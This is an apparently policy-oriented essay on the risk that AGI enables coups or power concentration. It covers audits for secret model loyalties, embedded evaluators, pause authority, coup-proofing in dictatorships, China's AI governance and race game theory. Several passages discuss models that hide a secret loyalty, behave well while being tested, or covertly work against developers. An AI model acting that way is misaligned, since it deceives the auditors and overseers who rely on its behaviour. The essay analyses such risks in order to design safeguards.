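An audit of this kind checks whether a model has goals that its users don't know about. Auditors cannot settle this just by questioning the model, because a disloyal one might behave well during the test. Forethought therefore wants them to see the model's inner workings, its training data and, ideally, full records of how the project built it. It also wants separate teams to handle separate stages of development. A digital fingerprint of the finished model would be stored in several secure places so that people could check whether anyone had altered the model.

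These measures are aimed at a project leader or an engineer. They would do much less to restrain a president, whose systems have no need to hide their loyalty. If the specification told military robots to obey the commander-in-chief, robots that did so would pass an audit. Restraining a president therefore depends on whether anyone outside the executive can read the specification and object to it. Forethought wants several outside parties to see the full text for military systems and the public to see a redacted version.

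Auditing also conflicts with secrecy, because evaluators don't want to reveal their test questions and developers don't want to hand over their models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot meant to get round this, which the auditing organisation AVERI reported in August. AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, while Google kept its own secrets. The test still required trusting Google for part of the process. A similar method might let auditors working for Congress test a secret model without exposing its secrets, though testing a model's answers reveals less about hidden loyalty than inspecting the model and its training.

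### Shared access and open logs

Forethought proposes sharing some AI abilities more widely than others. Only a few people should have access to weapons design abilities, overseen by several government bodies. Hacking abilities should go first to the people who defend critical systems. Staff and auditors should both have the best AI for AI research, so that nobody can use it to give an AI a loyalty that the others cannot detect. Skill in political strategy should go to the widest group, including representatives of every party. If only the president's party had an AI that could find every loophole in election law, its opponents would learn of each loophole only after the party had successfully used it.

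Members of Congress could use the model remotely without holding its weights, so giving them access need not make it much easier to steal. But whoever runs the computers could cut off their access. Congress could avoid this by running its own copy, which would give spies a second place to steal the weights from.

Logs of AI use might help reviewers detect preparations for a coup that a single conversation would not reveal. Much of this preparation would look like lawful lobbying, and finding a flaw in software is the first step both to repairing it and to exploiting it. Reviewers would therefore need to see a user's requests over many sessions and know the user's job. Forethought also suggests that the AI itself should alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

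### Several suppliers

Suppose each AI supplier has a 10% chance of being secretly disloyal, independently of the others. If one company supplies the whole army, there is a 10% chance that the whole army is compromised. If three companies each supply a third, the chance that all three are compromised falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27%.

Whether an army is safer with three AI suppliers than with one depends on whether the honest systems would resist a coup. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army's AI might be enough for a coup if the rest stood idle. Forethought wants AI from different projects to monitor one another, and wants developers to use several projects' AI when they design military systems. These measures would not stop a coup by a president whom every supplier's systems openly obeyed.

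### Authority to pause

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run, much as Toyota lets assembly workers stop the production line by pulling a cord. The employee would contact one designated colleague, who would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and a board would make the final decision. She recognises that someone might use this power for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

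A supermajority of the board would also have to approve each important step, such as starting to train a model, using it inside the project or giving it access to more systems. Before each vote, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. Congress would give the board its authority by law, and the board's members would be civilian experts. One of her models for choosing them is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from the same party. If a board like that required four votes, the president's party could not approve a step by itself.

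This part of her design comes closest to a check on the president, but she deliberately limits it. As far as possible, the board would judge whether a model is technically safe and leave its strategic uses to others, because she doesn't want the board to become too powerful. It might therefore have to approve a reliable model that officials meant to use against the opposition. A pause in training would not stop anyone from misusing a finished model. The president might also try to remove members who voted against him. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

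### One project or several

Overseers could install most of these safeguards more easily in a single project, because they would have one set of logs and one chain of command to watch, but a plotter would need to capture only that project.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this choice, taking "Western" to mean mostly American. Merging the companies, or closing all but one, would reduce racing among them but might not ease the race with China, which could merge its own companies in response. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but thieves would try harder. Centralising would more clearly concentrate power, because the project would have no rivals with the skill to expose its wrongdoing and no competition to make it sell its best models. The president could also work more closely with one project than with several. Forethought's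 best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain.

The paper considers a compromise in which one project trains the models and many companies adapt and sell them. The weakness is that officials can reverse the project's policy of sharing its models, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell its models to survive.

Some readers thought Forethought's paper *Should there be just one western AGI project?* underrated the danger of having several projects. One, replying on the forum LessWrong, compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some disastrous ones. If each draw carries an independent 5% risk, one project means a 5% chance of disaster and six mean about 26%. The paper's defenders answer that more projects also mean more attempts to get it right, and that one careful laboratory could show the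 others how.

The urn argument is about AI that escapes control, so it loses most of its force if AGI obeys its commanders. A version of it still applies to the commanders, since six projects give six leaders the chance to try to seize power. But each would be weaker than the head of a single project, and the other five would have a reason to stop a leader who tried.

The same reader makes a similar calculation about theft. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing from one large project and a 33% chance of stealing from each of three smaller ones, they have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of the three. Each small project would need to cut its risk to about 21% to bring the combined risk down to the large project's 50%. A defender of the paper expects that the government could provide strong security to between two and five projects.

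Another reader, commenting on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, says that the case against a single project depends on thinking an AI takeover unlikely. The paper puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who agrees with Christiano that the chance of a takeover could be 50% might reasonably prefer one cautious project, even at a greater risk of dictatorship.

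Centralising AI development might also slow it down. One commenter argues that the Manhattan Project sped up work on the bomb because hardly anyone in the West had been working on it, but that merging a field that is already busy can hold it back, as happened in fusion research. Others reply that fusion was slow because it had to wait for better magnets and computers. If the first commenter is right, a state that merges its AI companies to win the race could lose ground.

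One of the paper's defenders later wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six. Two would at least give each project a competent critic. To stop one from pulling far ahead, the government could require the leader to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Outside evaluators now work inside some AI companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model design.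 Anthropic can require them to redact information in a few categories agreed in advance, but it cannot veto what they publish. The evaluators may say publicly whether they thought a redaction was justified.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell says the comparison counts against the company, because big banks get whole teams of examiners and six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab.

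On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible partners but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

These evaluators mostly look for accidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns models that covertly work against their developers. Evaluators might still find a secret loyalty by chance, since a model that secretly serves a company's chief executive and one that pursues its own goals both have to conceal what they are doing. But none of these arrangements makes evaluators responsible for checking what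 executives and officials order an obedient model to do.

The laws have a similar gap. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from an AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A chief executive using an obedient AI to take over a government would mostly fall outside that definition. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* (2026), a commentary by LayerLens, which sells AI evaluations. But the EU's law exempts AI used only for military or national security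 purposes.

If the evaluators moved into a state project, they would need security clearances, which officials could refuse. A government could also classify METR's reports, whereas Anthropic cannot veto them.

### Safeguards under race pressure

Suppose a state is six weeks ahead of a rival and both build new models at the same pace, but only the leader spends two weeks auditing each model before using it to build the next. After three models the lead would be gone, and officials would have to choose between the audits and the race.

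The choice gets harder as AI takes over the research. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if automation made development 30 times faster, human review might take at least 30 times as many hours. She wants a hard limit on the speed-up, which a racing government would see as giving up its main advantage. She concedes that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would in effect delay AGI until the science improves. She thinks the project should accept that delay, though a state that did so would no longer be racing in the strict sense.

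One proposed safeguard, meant to reduce the pressure to rush, is to have an office separate from the AGI project track China's AI progress, because the people building AGI would have a reason to exaggerate the threat. Some Manhattan Project scientists later blamed that project's haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. A separate office would help if China were further behind than people feared, but not if the race were close.

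The safeguards most likely to last are those that hardly slow the work, such as logs, fingerprints and a rule that several officers must approve an order. Shared access also takes little time, but it is less likely to last because a single leak would give officials a reason to restrict access again.

Forethought argues that even safeguards a leader could remove are worth having, because some people would seize power only if it were easy, and removing a safeguard takes effort and alerts others. It adds that nearly everyone has a reason to support limits before they know who will be in a position to seize power. Neither American party knows in late 2026 who will be president on January 20, 2029, when Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to be under way or close. Both therefore have a reason to support limits that take effect by then, though Trump has less reason to accept any that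 would bind him now.

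## The same danger in authoritarian states

Most of the safeguards proposed for an American project rely on a legislature, an opposition party or somebody the president cannot dismiss, and a dictator faces few such limits. He still has something to lose at home by winning a race to AGI, because his own insiders are usually the greatest threat to him. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to a figure cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015).

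In a personal dictatorship, the political order is little more than the ruler and his allies. A ruling party, however, has rules, often informal, about who leads it and how colleagues can remove the leader. In October 1964 the Soviet leadership voted Nikita Khrushchev out of office with the KGB's support. If machines that obeyed only Khrushchev had controlled Moscow, he could have ignored the vote. AGI could help a ruler's guards overthrow him or help him escape his party's control.

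### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) traces it to repression. A dictator who faces mass, organised and possibly violent opposition needs the army to defeat it, and the army can use that need to demand power. Svolik finds that armies are most likely to intervene in politics when the threat from the population is moderate, because a ruler who faces little opposition can keep his army weak, and one who faces a great deal will probably concede whatever the generals want.

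McMahon and Slantchev add that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. Suppose his coup would succeed with probability *p*, and his army would defeat an outside threat with probability *w*. Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving the present ruler is worth *b*, defeat is worth 0, and attempting a coup reduces the value of his outcome by *c*. He can expect *bw* if he stays loyal and *pw* − *c* if he rebels, so he will rebel only if *w*(*p* − *b*) is greater than *c*.

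Let *p* be 0.8, *b* 0.4 and *c* 0.1. If his army has an 80% chance against the outside threat, rebellion is worth 0.54 and loyalty 0.32, so he rebels. If a more serious threat cuts that chance to 20%, rebellion is worth 0.06 and loyalty 0.08, so he stays loyal. There is some evidence for this effect. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged conflicts between states.

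In the model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always choose a combination of pay and resources that keeps his generals loyal, though this sometimes means a weaker army. The dilemma returns when the generals know more about the threat than he does. He may keep the army weak because he expects a small threat and then face a large one that defeats it, or he may prepare for a large threat and give the generals enough to overthrow him if it turns out to be small.

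The model was not about AI, but it has two worrying implications for a race. The engineers on an AGI project would know far better than the ruler how close a rival was, so they would have the advantage that makes generals dangerous in the model. A decisive victory would also remove the outside threat, so a ruler's guards might be most dangerous just after they had won the race for him. In the example, when *w* is 1, rebellion is worth 0.7 to the general and loyalty only 0.4.

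Guards can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have less reason to save the ruler from an uprising. A good AI laboratory would also have less reason to save the ruler, since any new government would want to keep its engineers.

### Coup-proofing and its price

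*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their regimes from their own armies. The regimes gave the most sensitive posts to relatives or members of a trusted religious or tribal group, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They also trained regular officers well, partly because a skilled officer can see how risky a coup would be, and spent heavily on all of this.

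In June 1973, Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, came close to seizing power despite poor organisation and little political support, which taught the country's leaders the value of rival agencies. In Syria in 1984, President Hafez al-Asad was ill, and his brother Rifaat, who commanded the largest force in Damascus, seemed ready to replace him. Hafez brought other units into the capital, and Rifaat backed down after a standoff of several weeks.

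Dividing an army makes it fight worse. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt gave its new Soviet tanks to the brigades that would lead the attack. Syria gave the same model to divisions in the rear and to its Republican Guard, which then lost many of the tanks in a small, isolated attack. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) found in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that the more a state coup-proofs relative to its opponent, the worse it performs in battle.

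Researchers disagree about how much coup-proofing protects rulers. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which uses worldwide data from 1961 to 2000, finds that rival forces and generous military funding both deter coup attempts. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that coup-proofing gives rulers more time in power but leaves the risk of a coup high for as long as they stay. De Bruin, in *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, says coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep some security forces outside the military's command.

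Coup-proofing might push a ruler towards a race. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders who have weakened their armies by coup-proofing them try to compensate with alliances or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. AGI could be another way to make up for a weak army.

### New guards for old

Quinlivan shows that the number of people a ruler can trust limits coup-proofing. The Alawites, the Asads' minority group, made up about 12% of Syria's population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. Controlling a country in open conflict can take 20 per 1,000, as it did in Northern Ireland. Saddam Hussein's own tribe was only about 0.1% of Iraq's population, or roughly one man of that age for every 7,000 Iraqis. But if each of those men had commanded about 140 obedient robots, the tribe could have matched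 the Northern Ireland ratio on its own.

Even a despot must lead his guards "like men, by their opinion", according to the remark by Hume that opens Svolik (2012), *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*. Machines would also free the ruler from this need, because he would only have to control the instructions they receive.

But whoever writes those instructions could make the machines secretly loyal to himself. Instead of thousands of soldiers, whom he understands fairly well, the ruler would depend on a few engineers whose work he cannot check. Dragu and Przeworski, in *Preventive Repression*, show that security agents who stop opposition before it can organise gain political influence over their ruler. Engineers who ran an automated surveillance system would be in a similar position.

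As in a joint project, the danger would be much smaller if nobody could act alone. Rival laboratories could lower it further by inspecting one another's systems, much as rival security agencies do.

The ruler gains most if several teams can check the machines, no team can change them alone, and he can replace anyone involved. The builders gain most if one laboratory supplies everything and only its staff understand it. If AGI could eventually maintain and inspect itself, the ruler might need hardly anyone, but he would still have to trust whoever trained the system that did the inspecting.

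He would also have to survive the changeover. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) notes that dictators who divide their armed forces run a significant risk of military retaliation. Generals who saw that robots were about to replace them would have a reason to move against him first.

### The Party and the gun

China's Communist Party has worried about controlling its army since before it governed the country. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) still belongs to the Party, not the state. Political commissars share authority with commanders, and the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, controls both the army and the paramilitary People's Armed Police. The commission does not command the ordinary police or the main civilian intelligence agency.

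These arrangements have not always decided who rules. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, the unit that guarded the Party's leaders arrested his widow and three of her allies on behalf of their rivals. The unit's head, Wang Dongxing, soon became a vice-chairman of the Party.

Xi has removed most of the senior officers he chose himself. Six officers joined him on the Central Military Commission in October 2022. By the end of January 2026 the Party had expelled three of them, including a former defence minister and the man who oversaw the army's political loyalty, and had placed two more under investigation. Most of the official accusations concern corruption, but the army's newspaper also accused the two under investigation, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, of undermining the chairman's final authority over the armed forces.

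Outsiders cannot tell how true these accusations are. The purges show that Xi can dismiss almost any general, which suggests that the Party's control is strong. They also suggest that he does not trust the people he promotes, and a leader who distrusts his officers has an obvious reason to want AI soldiers that cannot plot. But he would then have to judge the loyalty of the engineers who build them, and he has apparently misjudged generals he had known for years.

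The Communist Party has more power over China's AI companies than the US government has over American ones. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant from selling shares to the public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. A state-backed investor holds 1% of a key subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of its directors. China's intelligence law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. A Chinese laboratory could hardly sue the defence ministry for excluding it, as Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

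This control makes a coup by a company leader less likely, but it does not let officials understand the models. It may also depend on having several good laboratories, since the Party can punish one and use another. If Beijing merged them for fear of losing a race, the head of the merged project would be in the position Kzar held in Iraq.

### What Beijing means by political security

Chinese officials already treat threats to the Party's rule as threats to national security. The country's 2015 security law calls political security fundamental, and in official usage political security means above all the safety of the Party's leadership and the socialist system. In its 2017 AI plan, the government hopes the technology will help maintain social stability by detecting changes in public mood early, but also warns that AI could disrupt government and society.

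Chinese rules from 2023 forbid public AI services to produce content that incites people to subvert state power. A 2024 technical standard required developers to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. Such a test can show that a chatbot will not criticise the Party, but it would not show whether a military system secretly served the engineer who trained it.

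Xi has said since 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. An official safety framework published in September 2025 also discusses AI escaping human control. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese scientists including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Western colleagues in calling for a ban on AI systems that unduly increase their own power.

These statements concern disobedient machines, hostile foreigners and citizens who might misuse AI, and contain little about insiders who command obedient systems. But nobody in China could safely publish an essay on how engineers might depose Xi, so the lack of such essays is poor evidence of what he or his colleagues believe.

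### Is Beijing racing?

China competes hard in AI, but there is much less evidence that it is racing to superintelligence. Its 2017 plan aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Party's Politburo called for attention to "general AI," a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and in the same sentence told officials to guard against the risks. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly sets goals for using AI throughout the economy.

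Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That is probably too strong. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence in September 2025. But these are the ambitions of companies, and American labs had similar ones for years before their government spoke of a race. A secret state programme is possible, but it would need a great many advanced chips, which China has struggled to obtain.

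### Do the rivals share an interest in restraint?

If an American president and a Chinese leader both feared that insiders would use AGI against them, each would have his own reason to slow down. If the Chinese leader instead expected AGI to make him safer, that common interest would disappear. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state that races alone gets 4, and each state gets 3 if both hold back. Suppose the danger at home lowers the value of a lone American victory to 2.5, while a lone Chinese victory is still worth 4 to China's leader. The United States would now prefer that both hold back, but China would race whatever the United States did. The United States would then race too, because it would get 2 by racing and 0 by being left behind.

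The Chinese leader's interests may also differ from those of the Party. An obedient robot army could remove his senior colleagues' power to oust him and their protection from him, so they have more to fear from it than he does. They are in a weak position to object, given how easily he has dismissed generals.

A leader is most likely to favour restraint while he still depends on a few builders whom he cannot check. Once he trusted the machines, rightly or wrongly, he would lose this reason for restraint. That is a reason to seek an agreement early, though it would remain unclear whether either side could trust the other to keep it.

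Even a dictator who gains security from AI might accept limits on superintelligence. To watch his population and replace unreliable guards, he needs capable, obedient machines, not a lead over the United States. An agreement that stopped both countries short of superintelligence could let him keep those machines and remove the risk of an American system that could overthrow him. The limit would be hard to draw, because machines good enough to replace his officials might also be good enough to do AI research. The agreement would also have a moral drawback, since it would leave the Chinese people with a government that was even harder to remove. An American victory might also leave them with such a government, and nonplus ranks an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies among the most likely routes to rule by a handful of people.

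## Domestic risk as a cost in national security decisions

A government deciding whether to race to AGI usually weighs the threat from its rivals. Whether it should also consider threats from its own insiders depends on what national security is meant to protect.

### What national security protects

The political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned in "National Security as an Ambiguous Symbol" (1952) that people use "national security" to mean different things, and that the phrase lets anyone put an attractive label on a policy he already favours. He defined security as the absence of threats to "acquired values", the things a nation already has and wants to keep. These usually include at least territory and independence, but a nation can add others. Wolfers also thought that security comes in degrees and that each increase means giving up something else the nation values, so at some point it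 may reasonably decide that it has enough.

Constitutional government is an acquired value for most Americans, so under Wolfers's definition a threat to it is a threat to national security, whether it comes from Beijing or Washington. But Wolfers lets each nation choose its own values, so his definition allows a government to treat domestic threats as security threats without requiring it to.

In 1862 Congress wrote an oath to defend the Constitution "against all enemies, foreign and domestic", and federal officials and military officers still swear to do so. Because they promise to defend the Constitution rather than the country's territory, a president who used the army to stay in power would fit the phrase "domestic enemy" well. Unfortunately, a president could also apply the phrase to anyone he chose. Congress had Confederate sympathisers in mind in 1862, and the officials who ran the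 loyalty checks of the 1940s and 1950s also thought they were looking for domestic enemies.

A country could also lose its constitutional government through its own efforts to defend itself. In "The Garrison State" (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell imagined a world in which the constant danger of war had made "specialists on violence" the most powerful group in society. This would not require a coup. Rulers would keep the language of democracy, but voting would become a ceremony, and the state would judge everything by what it added to military strength. Lasswell presented this as a possibility to guard against, not a forecast.

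The United States did not become a garrison state during the Cold War. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), Aaron Friedberg credits Americans' dislike of strong government, which limited taxes and conscription and led officials to buy weapons from private companies instead of making them in state factories. This is good evidence that a democracy can compete with a dangerous rival for forty years and survive. But the government needed the Americans who resisted, as taxpayers and possible conscripts. Even the rulers in Lasswell's garrison state had to worry about morale, because they needed everyone to work. A state with AGI might not need its people's work, so their resistance might restrain it less.

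Katzke and Futerman's argument has a gap. They assume that states put their own survival first, a view called defensive realism, and then count the end of liberal democracy among the reasons a state would not want to race. But a United States ruled by a dictator would still have its territory, army and independence, so it would have survived in the usual sense of the word. The danger to liberal democracy gives a state a reason for restraint only if survival includes the survival of its political order, as it would for an official who took seriously the oath to defend the Constitution.

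### Adding the danger at home

Katzke and Futerman use an invented example to show why a state might race despite the risks. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage, and the United States regards these outcomes as equally bad. Since 10% is less than 20%, the United States builds superintelligence.

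The example leaves out the danger from insiders, which Katzke and Futerman discuss elsewhere in the paper. Let *c* be the chance that insiders capture the state if the AI stays under control. The AI stays under control 90% of the time, so the total risk of building is 0.10 + 0.90*c*. If capture is as bad as the other outcomes, building is the worse choice when that total exceeds 0.20, meaning *c* is above about 11%.

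That threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Risk if the US races | Risk if it does not | Racing is worse if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 + 0.90*c* | 0.20 | 11% |
| Capture is half as bad as the other outcomes | 0.10 + 0.45*c* | 0.20 | 22% |
| Not racing also carries a 5% risk of capture | 0.10 + 0.90*c* | 0.24 | 16% |
| Both of these changes | 0.10 + 0.45*c* | 0.22 | 27% |
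| China's chance is 40% if the US holds back | 0.10 + 0.90*c* | 0.40 | 33% |
| Racing also carries a 5% risk of defeat or a ruinous war | 0.145 + 0.855*c* | 0.20 | 6% |

The 5% risk of capture without a race applies only to the 80% of cases in which China does not build a superintelligence, so it adds four percentage points. Where capture is half as bad as Chinese domination, the table gives its probability half weight. If someone thinks capture is less than a ninth as bad, racing would not be the worse choice even if *c* were 100%.

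The 23% estimate in *Paths to extreme power concentration* cannot be used as *c* because it includes victory by a foreign autocracy, which the example already counts.

A decision about whether to race should count only the domestic risk that racing adds. Companies are already trying to build AGI, and their leaders or a president could misuse it even without a race. Katzke and Futerman's example compares building a superintelligence with not building one, but a state could also build one slowly.

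Suppose that if the United States takes its time, there is a 20% chance that China reaches AGI first. If China does not, the American project carries a 5% risk of losing control and, if control holds, a 12% risk of capture. The total risk is about 33%. Now suppose that racing removes the danger from China but raises the risk of losing control to 10% and the risk of capture by only three points, to 15%. The total is then 23.5%, so racing is the better choice, even though *c* is above the 11% in the first row of the table.

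If a slow project could instead cut both of its own risks to 2%, its total would be about 23%, almost the same as for racing. So an opponent of racing has to show both that an obedient AGI would be dangerous at home and that either a slower project would be much safer or holding back would make China less likely to race.

### The trust dilemma

That last possibility is the main reason Katzke and Futerman favour an agreement. They think the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable outcomes, but both states prefer restraint.

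Their payoff table gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0, but the table doesn't show whose number comes first. Game theorists usually put the row player's number first. Read that way, the lone racer gets 0 and the state that held back gets 2, so holding back is better whatever the other state does and there is no dilemma. But the accompanying text requires the lone racer to get 2 and the state left behind to get 0, which matches the table only if the column player's number comes first. This slip in presentation does not affect the argument.

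The payoffs also determine how much trust a state needs. If the chance that the other state holds back is *t*, then holding back is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*). Holding back is better once *t* is above one in nine, or about 11%. (The match with the first threshold in the earlier table is a coincidence.) Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But the threshold is this low because mutual restraint is valued at 10, which reflects their view that a race would be terrible. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

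A danger at home lowers the payoffs for racing. It falls fully on a state that wins alone, partly on each state when both race, since either might win, and not at all on a state left behind. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the danger at home lowers the winner's payoff by *d*, and each state has an even chance of winning when both race, then a lone racer gets 4 − *d*, and each state gets 2 − *d*/2 on average when both race.

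If *d* is less than 1, both still race. If *d* is 2, each will hold back if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. If *d* is 3, being 20% sure is enough. A danger at home could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, even without the risks of war or loss of control. But the danger has to be large, and both leaders have to see it as a cost, which a Chinese leader would not do if he expected AGI to protect him from his generals.

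Katzke and Futerman also argue that states could check compliance. They draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's finding that arms control is most likely to work when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not integrated into the economy. Otherwise inspectors either learn too little or see secrets unrelated to the treaty. Katzke and Futerman think that AI in general does not meet these conditions but that superintelligence does, because a project would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and no part of the economy would depend on a system that did not yet exist.

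This was easier to believe in December 2024. The companies closest to superintelligence now also sell AI to millions of customers, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which of its chips are being used to develop the next model. Inspectors who counted chips would also not learn who could give orders to the finished system. An agreement that stopped both countries short of superintelligence would reduce the danger at home, but one that only kept them equally advanced might not.

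### Objections to counting it

Nobody has evidence for a precise value of *c*, because no state has ever had AGI. Katzke and Futerman chose 10% and 20% only as illustrations. Supporters and opponents of racing could choose values that suit them, such as 3% or 30%, which makes it hard for the calculation to settle the argument. But a government that leaves the domestic danger out of the calculation is in effect guessing that *c* is zero, which is harder to defend than most other guesses.

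Another objection is that foreign domination would be worse than a dictatorship at home and harder to undo. A domestic dictator would probably want the country to prosper, and domestic dictatorships often end. Spain held free elections within two years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975, and South Koreans won the right to elect their president directly in 1987 after months of protest. This is a good reason to treat capture as less bad than defeat, and the table includes a row for that view. But South Korea's rulers gave way partly because they could not be sure what would happen if they sent in the army. A ruler with an obedient automated force would not face that uncertainty, so history probably makes domestic dictatorship look more reversible than it would be.

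Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the usual case for racing rests on a nation's own interest, and that a moral case would have to consider everyone's interests. An American dictator with a decisive military advantage could dominate other countries as easily as a Chinese one, so people in Brazil or India, for example, might see little difference between the two.

The oldest objection is that people can make the same charge against any strong defence. Opponents of the US Constitution in 1787 and 1788 argued that a standing army would destroy liberty. The United States has kept a large one since the Second World War, and the army has never seized power. If Americans had refused to build it for fear of a coup, they would have greatly weakened their defence to avoid something that didn't happen.

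The domestic risk counted against AGI therefore has to come from something that ordinary armies lack. The best candidate is that AGI lets its commanders act without other people's consent. Obedient robot police would let them do that at home, but missile interceptors would not. A government could then assign a high domestic risk to some parts of an AGI programme and almost none to others, a distinction that a general objection to militarism would not support.

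### Who would do the counting

Even if a government accepted all this, the officials weighing the risks might be the ones who stood to gain. A president who expected to command the AGI would not count his own seizure of power as a loss. He would set the badness of that kind of capture to zero, which leaves 10% against 20%, so he would race however large *c* was. He would still worry about a seizure by a company leader or a general. We should therefore expect governments to count the danger from companies, spies and disobedient AI systems but leave out the danger from themselves.

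Unlike the president, most officials would lose their influence along with everyone else if an AGI project undermined the political order, and the party out of power has good reason to weigh that risk. In the early 1970s, many members of Congress stopped trusting the Nixon administration's budget figures, and in 1974 Congress created the Congressional Budget Office. A similar office could study an AGI project and report how many people would have to agree before the project's systems could act against Congress or the courts.

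The intelligence agencies would be a poor choice for estimating domestic risk, because judging which American leaders might seize power is political spying of the kind the Church Committee condemned. An office that studied the rules for giving orders rather than the people who give them would avoid that problem, but it would need access to secret projects.

### What governments count now

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on October 4, 2026, has the broadest job of any American body in weighing AI's risks. Despite its name, it deals with AI of every kind. The name follows Trump's September 29 order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents.

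Hindustan Times, citing media reports, describes the group's charter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members, and the former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants. None of the people named is a judge or a member of Congress. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

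The task force's report is supposed to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts the task force's 120 days from October 15, when the charter was adopted, which would make the report due on February 12, 2027. Counting from October 4 would make it due on February 1.

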